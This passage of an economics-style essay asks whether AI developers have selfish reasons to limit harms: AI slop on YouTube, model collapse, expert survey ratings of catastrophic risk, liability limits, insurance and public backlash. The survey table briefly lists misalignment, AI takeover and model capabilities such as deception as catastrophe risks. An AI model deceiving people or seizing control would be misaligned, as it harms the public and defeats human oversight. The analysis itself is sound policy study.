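Holding people's attention is worth far more. Meta, which builds AI models, also owns Facebook and Instagram. In October 2025 its short-video service, Reels, was earning money at a rate of more than $50 billion a year, and people had made over 20 billion images with its AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. On its earnings call that month, Meta (2025) credited AI recommendations with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook in one quarter.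 Most Reels revenue presumably comes from videos that people filmed. But an advertisement earns Meta money whether the video next to it is true or false, as long as people keep watching.

Platforms lose something if they fill up with rubbish. Kapwing looked at 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels and found 278 that posted only AI-made videos. Together, those channels had 63 billion views and earned about $117 million a year (Dömös, 2026, *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*). Google, which owns YouTube, has since acted against channels like these.

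- By June 2026 YouTube had shut down 16 channels with 4.7 billion views, as Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*.
- In July it barred repetitive or emotionally manipulative videos from earning advertising money, along with videos in which AI characters discuss sensitive topics, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！* (2026).
- In December it stopped paying for AI-generated music, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*.

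This is the best evidence that a company can have a selfish reason to limit machine-made content. But that reason is mostly to keep viewers and advertisers happy, so it applies less to a gripping invented news story, which keeps people watching, than to a thousand near-identical songs, which drive them away. Taking away advertising money also does little to stop someone who wants to swing an election and doesn't need it. YouTube still allows AI-generated videos that follow its rules (McClure, 2026, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*), and in May Google began offering its new video generator, Gemini Omni Flash, inside YouTube's short-video service.

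Google has also put an invisible watermark, SynthID, on more than 100 billion AI-made images and videos. OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs are adopting it, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). This could help the public a good deal, since Pichai cites research in which people recognised high-quality fake videos only about a quarter of the time. But a watermark shows where a picture came from, not whether its caption is true, and a determined liar can use a tool that doesn't add one.

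### Models that learn from models

AI companies train language models largely on text from the web. If their products fill the web with machine-made text, their own next models may learn from it and get worse, which researchers call model collapse.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the process as a loop. A company trains a model on human writing. Some of the text that model produces goes into the training data for the next model, and so on.

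Rare topics tend to disappear first. Suppose one human-written page in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If the next model learns only from those pages, it will learn nothing about the disease, and neither will any model after it. Even if a page or two mentions it, the disease can still disappear in a later round. Real models also make mistakes, which later models copy.

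Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in 2024. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that training indiscriminately on model-made text caused "irreversible defects", in which rare events vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed. Another theoretical result was that as little as 0.1% machine-made data in a training set could stop a model from improving as the set grew.

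Companies can keep training on human writing, though, and later research on doing so is more reassuring. In the example, if every new training set also includes 1,000 fresh human-written pages, the disease has a 63% chance of returning in each round, even if all the earlier models missed it. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) reports that mixing in fresh real data each time keeps a model's errors from growing without limit. Other researchers found that keeping the original human data when adding machine-made data also helps.

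These remedies have limits. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that piling up data this way can prevent a collapse but can't make models better from one round to the next. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. A small, fixed proportion doesn't seem to be enough.

Companies can also choose their data more carefully. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), researchers trained an image model on 32,768 real pictures, had it generate 10,000 more, and pooled all of these with 10,000 new real pictures. A model trained on 40,000 pictures selected from the pool for variety beat the original model, and did far better than one trained on 40,000 selected at random. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tested a training method that ignores words the model already predicts with high confidence, because a machine is more likely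 to have written them. Models trained this way tolerated over 2.3 times as much machine-made data before they began to collapse.

The products themselves show little sign of collapse. Pichai said in May 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the earlier 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks, even though AI text had been spreading across the web for more than three years. Better methods could be hiding some damage from poorer data. But about three-quarters of web pages still contain no AI text, and archives from before 2022 will remain available. Dolezal and colleagues add that the later stages of training will probably be unaffected, because they mostly use data that companies generate for the purpose.

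### Cleaning the data or cleaning the web

A company worried about model collapse can filter its training data, rely on old archives, or pay publishers and experts for new writing. These steps protect its models but don't improve the web for anyone else.

Cutting its own output would be a much worse deal for a company. Suppose its models wrote a fifth of all the AI text on the web. If it stopped selling them for writing web pages and people wrote those pages themselves, the share of pages with AI text would fall from 24% to about 19%. Its rivals would get the same cleaner web without giving up any sales, and could take its customers as well. A company that already held a large store of human writing might even prefer a polluted web, since newcomers would find it harder to collect good data.

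The text that harms a model also differs from the text that harms a citizen. A filter that removes machine-made text would keep a lie written by a person and discard an accurate page edited by AI. Model collapse therefore gives companies a good reason to care where their training data comes from, but hardly any reason to care whether the public is well informed.

Watermarks are a partial exception, because a label that helps the public recognise a fake could also help a company keep that fake out of its training data. Watermarks are most useful for both purposes when many companies adopt them, so even selfish companies might cooperate on them in a way that benefits the public.

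### Can developers buy better information?

Developers need reliable news and science to run their companies, so they could suffer if their own sources got worse. No one seems to have studied directly whether this is happening.

AI developers should find degraded public information easier to avoid than most people do. Government and university sites, which anyone can read for free, contain far less AI text than commercial ones. A rich developer can also subscribe to specialist publications, hire researchers to check a claim, or phone the scientist who made it. An AI company has its own experts and may have stronger models than the public can use.

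Spending money doesn't settle every question. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report that nobody had reached a conclusive answer when they wrote. Private researchers also depend on public ones. If fewer scientists published careful work, a developer could pay for some studies but could hardly replace a whole field.

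Developers may also be slow to notice a decline. In the survey by Dolezal and colleagues, 76% of regular AI users with an opinion agreed with the proposed harms of AI text, compared with 88% of those who seldom used AI. The regular users may be better informed, since the study confirmed only two of the six harms it tested. But they may also have got used to blander, more uniform text.

Degraded public information could affect how developers judge the other catastrophes, because the inequality in the first section depends on their own estimates of the risk. A developer who has read ten positive summaries of the same weak safety study might think ten people had checked it.

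## What do developers lose in a catastrophe they survive?

Developers who survive a catastrophe can still lose their wealth, company or reputation. The prospect of these losses might restrain those who have little reason to fear for their lives. A recent survey gives some idea of how much outsiders think developers stand to lose.

### How exposed experts think developers are

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the specialists surveyed, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks, but experts rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

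Respondents rated how vulnerable different groups are, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). AI users and members of the public affected by AI got a median of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Developers typically got 3 or 4, and suppliers of computing power and data got 2 on most risks. Saeri and colleagues attribute the developers' ratings to liability, reputation and regulation, since users and the public suffer most of the direct harm.

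A rating of 3 or 4 may overstate the danger to the people who build AI. In the survey, a developer was an organisation that creates AI models, and its vulnerability included its operations and assets as well as its people. A company could deserve a 4 because of lawsuits that would not physically harm its founder. The experts also disagreed most about the middle of the scale, reaching consensus on 81% of the ratings of 5 but only 14% of the ratings of 3. Of the 227 who said what kind of organisation they worked for, nine worked at a leading AI company, so people outside those companies supplied most of the ratings of developers' vulnerability.

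The experts' written comments differ a lot from one risk to another. One rated the developers' exposure to unemployment and inequality as "Low", because they capture the gains and face only some regulatory trouble and damage to their reputation. On false information, another expert raised the developers' rating because of possible lawsuits, bans and fines, but didn't expect these to be "game breaking". A third argued that no one was safe from false information, pointing out that a search for Google's video generator brings up scam sites posing as it.

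A comment on cyberattacks describes a more serious loss, the theft of a model. As training costs rise, stealing a model becomes more attractive than building one. This gives a company a strong selfish reason to guard its models, which also protects the public, because a thief could remove the safeguards. But it doesn't give the company a reason to withhold a model from paying customers who might misuse it.

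Only one of the published comments on developers' exposure concerns their deaths. In it, an expert says that every employee of an AI company "is threatened by the reckless AI development" of all the others. The expert also notes that a company whose AI caused human extinction would never have to pay for the casualties.

### How much of the danger would they survive?

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by September 2030, both if nobody adds new safeguards and if governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts. In the table, the 7% for false information comes from the trade publication PPC Land, and the last column is a judgement based on the previous sections.

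| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards | Danger to developers' lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Only in the worst cases |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Mainly in a very deadly pandemic |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | Mainly for those who lose the struggle |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | High in a takeover, complete in an extinction |
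| False information | 12.8% | 7% | Close to none |
| Inequality and unemployment | above 11% | 11% | Close to none |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

In the survey, "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The last two counted even if nobody died. The top half of this table is therefore less frightening for developers than it would be if "catastrophe" meant that everybody died.

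A catastrophe that killed a million people would kill about one person in 8,000. If the man in the earlier examples had an average chance of dying in it, one extra percentage point of risk would cost him $1,250, compared with $10 million for extinction.

Financial losses can count as catastrophic without any dramatic event. One expert said it would be a catastrophe if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, even if the world was otherwise flourishing. In comments on scams and cyberattacks, losses of $20 billion a year count as catastrophic, presumably because they add up to $100 billion over the five years. Developers could live through such losses and barely notice them.

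Earlier forecasting tournaments used a higher death threshold. At least one counted only disasters that killed 800 million people or more, and the probabilities for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, according to Saeri and colleagues. Those forecasts came from different people, and specialists in a danger tend to give higher estimates than good general forecasters. Hubinger, at Anthropic, also gives a far higher estimate of extinction risk, though it covers ten years. Still, the gap between roughly 20% and less than 0.5% suggests that most of the risk the experts had in mind comes from catastrophes that nearly all developers would survive.

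The exact share is impossible to calculate because the risks overlap. An AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The percentages can't simply be added, either. Those for weapons, power and false information total 52%, but the chance of at least one of these catastrophes would be about 44% if the three were independent and 21% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate a combined figure, and they think the outcomes are probably linked.

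The experts' estimates may also include harm that would occur without AI. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results on a forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the numbers would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, AI might have become associated with dangers that already existed. A developer's restraint can only prevent harm that AI adds. Criminals were running scams long before chatbots, so some of the losses in those comments would happen anyway.

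### Liability stops at what a company owns

If developers will probably survive, something other than death has to deter them. The obvious candidate is liability, a legal duty to compensate people for harm. A company that had to pay for all the damage it did would treat strangers' losses as its own, which would eliminate the externality, but no company can pay more than it has.

Suppose a company owns $100 billion and its next product adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident.

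| Damage from the accident | Expected cost to the public | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The middle column assumes that victims get nothing back. If an accident does up to $100 billion of damage, the company bears the full cost of being careless. Beyond that, its own expected cost stays at $1 billion. It would pay up to $1 billion for a precaution that removed the extra risk of a $10 trillion disaster, though the precaution would be worth a hundred times that to everyone else. It would pay nothing for an emergency system that reduced the damage from a disaster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion, because it would be bankrupt either way. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

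A judgment-proof company also buys too little insurance. At a fair price, full cover against a 1% chance of a $1 trillion accident costs $10 billion. A company with $100 billion can expect to lose only $1 billion without insurance, so it would be spending another $9 billion mostly to protect other people. A selfish company would insure its own $100 billion at most. Underinsurance leaves victims unpaid and also makes accidents more likely, because an insurer that had to cover the whole $1 trillion would want to inspect the company and would charge it more for being careless.

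AI companies are large, however. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. A loss of $100 billion, the bottom of the survey's catastrophic range, is under 7% of that, so the threat of having to pay for it could influence the company. As AI companies have become more valuable, they have had more to lose from a lawsuit.

But liability is a much weaker deterrent against disasters that kill a lot of people. If each life is worth $10 million, a million deaths cost $10 trillion, and Anthropic's entire value would cover 15% of that. Victims would get far less, because most of the share price reflects expected future profits, and a disaster on this scale would wipe out most of them.

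The people who run the company can lose even less. Shareholders normally risk only the money they have in their shares, so a founder of a bankrupt AI company could expect to keep his house and the proceeds of any shares he had already sold. The developer in the earlier examples would still lose $1 billion of shares if his company were ruined, so one extra percentage point of that risk costs him an expected $10 million, as much as the same extra risk of extinction. Many disasters could ruin a company without killing its owner, so the fear of losing his money could restrain him more often than the fear of dying. But the expected loss is only a tenth of the $100 million he expects to earn from taking the step.

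### What current law adds

Victims also have to win in court, which is easiest when they can point to a specific harm and a specific product. In May 2026, according to PPC Land, a civil court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries it shows with search results. Google's product had made the claims on its own page, so it was hard to blame anyone else. Winning is harder when a criminal has misused the model or when, as in CrowdStrike's case, a contract limits the damages.

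When a company breaks a safety rule, governments can also fine it before anyone gets hurt. The company still has money at that point, which avoids the bankruptcy problem. For the same reason, Tan wanted developers to put down a deposit before launching. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company selling $50 billion a year could owe $1.5 billion. In March 2026 the European Commission published draft rules on how it would investigate and fine these companies. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is negligible for a company worth a trillion dollars.

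MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests compulsory insurance as one way to make safety less of a competitive disadvantage. In the example above, a company that had to insure against $1 trillion of damage would pay about $10 billion if its risk was 1% and $20 billion if it was 2%. Avoiding the extra risk would therefore save it $10 billion, ten times as much as under liability alone. But the insurer could also go bankrupt if it didn't have enough capital to pay, and there is little data for setting the premium.

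Saeri and colleagues say the mechanisms that make other dangerous industries careful are "nascent or absent" for AI. They compare the experts' figures with American dam guidelines, under which a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would probably count as intolerable and force the owner to act. Their experts hold developers and governments mainly responsible for reducing AI risks, and Saeri and colleagues worry that both groups' efforts could weaken together. A company under pressure from its rivals has a reason to lobby for looser rules, which make it easier for those rivals to cut corners.

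### Planning for a revolt

An angry public can act against AI companies without proving anything in court, and the companies seem to take that possibility seriously. In October 2026 Axios reported that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had been running exercises like the Pentagon's war games. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, summarises the scenarios, which included a massive cyberattack enabled by the companies' products and a political revolt after a catastrophe their models had set off. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" and said it didn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

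Public opinion already gives the companies reason to worry. Wilkins cites a Wall Street Journal poll from late September in which 63% of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development, and a Politico survey in which about two-thirds were at least moderately anxious about AI destroying humanity. The day after the Axios report, Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (2026) quoted Senator Bernie Sanders demanding that Congress pause advanced AI now. If a catastrophe turned that mood into law, a company could lose its whole business even if it lost no lawsuits.

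Some of the anger has already become violent. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, but the attack put a developer's life at risk, which mass unemployment or a flood of fake news would not do directly.

Violence against developers is a crime, and it is also a bad deterrent. The threat of an attack would make developers more careful only if being careful made an attack less likely. Altman's attacker did not wait for a catastrophe, and someone who hates the whole industry may not distinguish a careful company from a reckless one. The head of a famous company is also an easier target than an unknown engineer, whatever either has done. A rich developer can respond to the threat by hiring guards, which protects their family without making the product safer.

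### Preventing the disaster or defending the company

A company that fears a backlash can try to prevent the disaster or try to suffer less afterwards. War games might help with both. A team that rehearses a cyberattack may discover that it has no quick way to shut off a hacker's access, and fix that. But the scenarios Wilkins describes begin after something has gone wrong and deal with the company's response. He also mentions a September report that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI protest movements. Such a system might warn staff of an attack like the one on Altman's home, but it would not make an AI model any safer.

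Defence can make prevention look like a poor investment. Suppose a company would lose $100 billion in a revolt and puts the chance of a disaster that would start one at 10%. A safety programme costing $1.5 billion would cut the chance to 8%, saving the company $2 billion on average, so it is worth buying. Now suppose the company can also spend $500 million on lawyers, lobbyists and security to halve its losses in a revolt. At a 10% risk, this saves $5 billion on average, so the company does it. But the safety programme now reduces the chance of losing $50 billion rather than $100 billion, which makes it worth only $1 billion. That is less than it costs, so the company drops it.

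The nuclear industry offers a more hopeful precedent. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. An accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the companies, so each had a selfish reason to care how the others ran theirs.

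One expert in the Delphi study thinks developers will want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" for the same reason. This expert suggests that they set up a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and use it to police each other and set minimum standards. If five companies shared a $50 billion claim equally, each would pay $10 billion. Each would save $100 million, on average, if the chance of such an accident at a rival fell by one percentage point. The expert thinks the arrangement would take only "a little bit of coordination" within an industry, perhaps with some encouragement from the government, but is less sure that it would work between countries.

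A mutual insurer could also set standards that suit its members and lobby against stricter ones. US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after Three Mile Island, an accident that frightened them but left them in business.

### Harms without a culprit

Public anger might cost AI companies money over some harms they can't be sued for. A graduate who never gets a first job can't sue anyone for it, because no one can say which company's software does the work she would have been hired to do. She can still vote for a politician who wants to tax AI companies or stop them, even if she doesn't know which company was responsible.

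But because a backlash would hit the whole industry, it gives each company little reason to behave better. Suppose five equal companies would lose $500 billion between them in a backlash over jobs, and one of them could make the backlash one percentage point less likely by refusing to sell software that replaces workers. That would reduce its own expected losses by $1 billion and its rivals' by $4 billion in total, and the rivals would also take its customers. The company would probably do better to pay for retraining schemes and advertisements about new jobs, or leave the problem to its rivals. One of the Delphi experts argued that the makers of chatbots shouldn't be responsible for call-centre workers, since employers decide whom to dismiss. A company could make the same fairly reasonable argument in public.

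There is also no obvious moment for people to revolt over slow harms. Everyone knows when a blackout happened, and reporters may find out within days whose model the hackers used. Trust in the news might decline over ten years, with no one sure when the decline became serious or how much of it was due to AI. A chief executive who expects to leave in five years has little reason to fear an investigation that is fifteen years away.

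Two of the catastrophes would also weaken the public's ability to punish anyone. People who can't agree on what is true may blame the wrong company, and a small group that no longer answers to voters or courts can ignore public anger. Company heads in that group would have little to fear from the public, even though it would have good reason to be angry with them.
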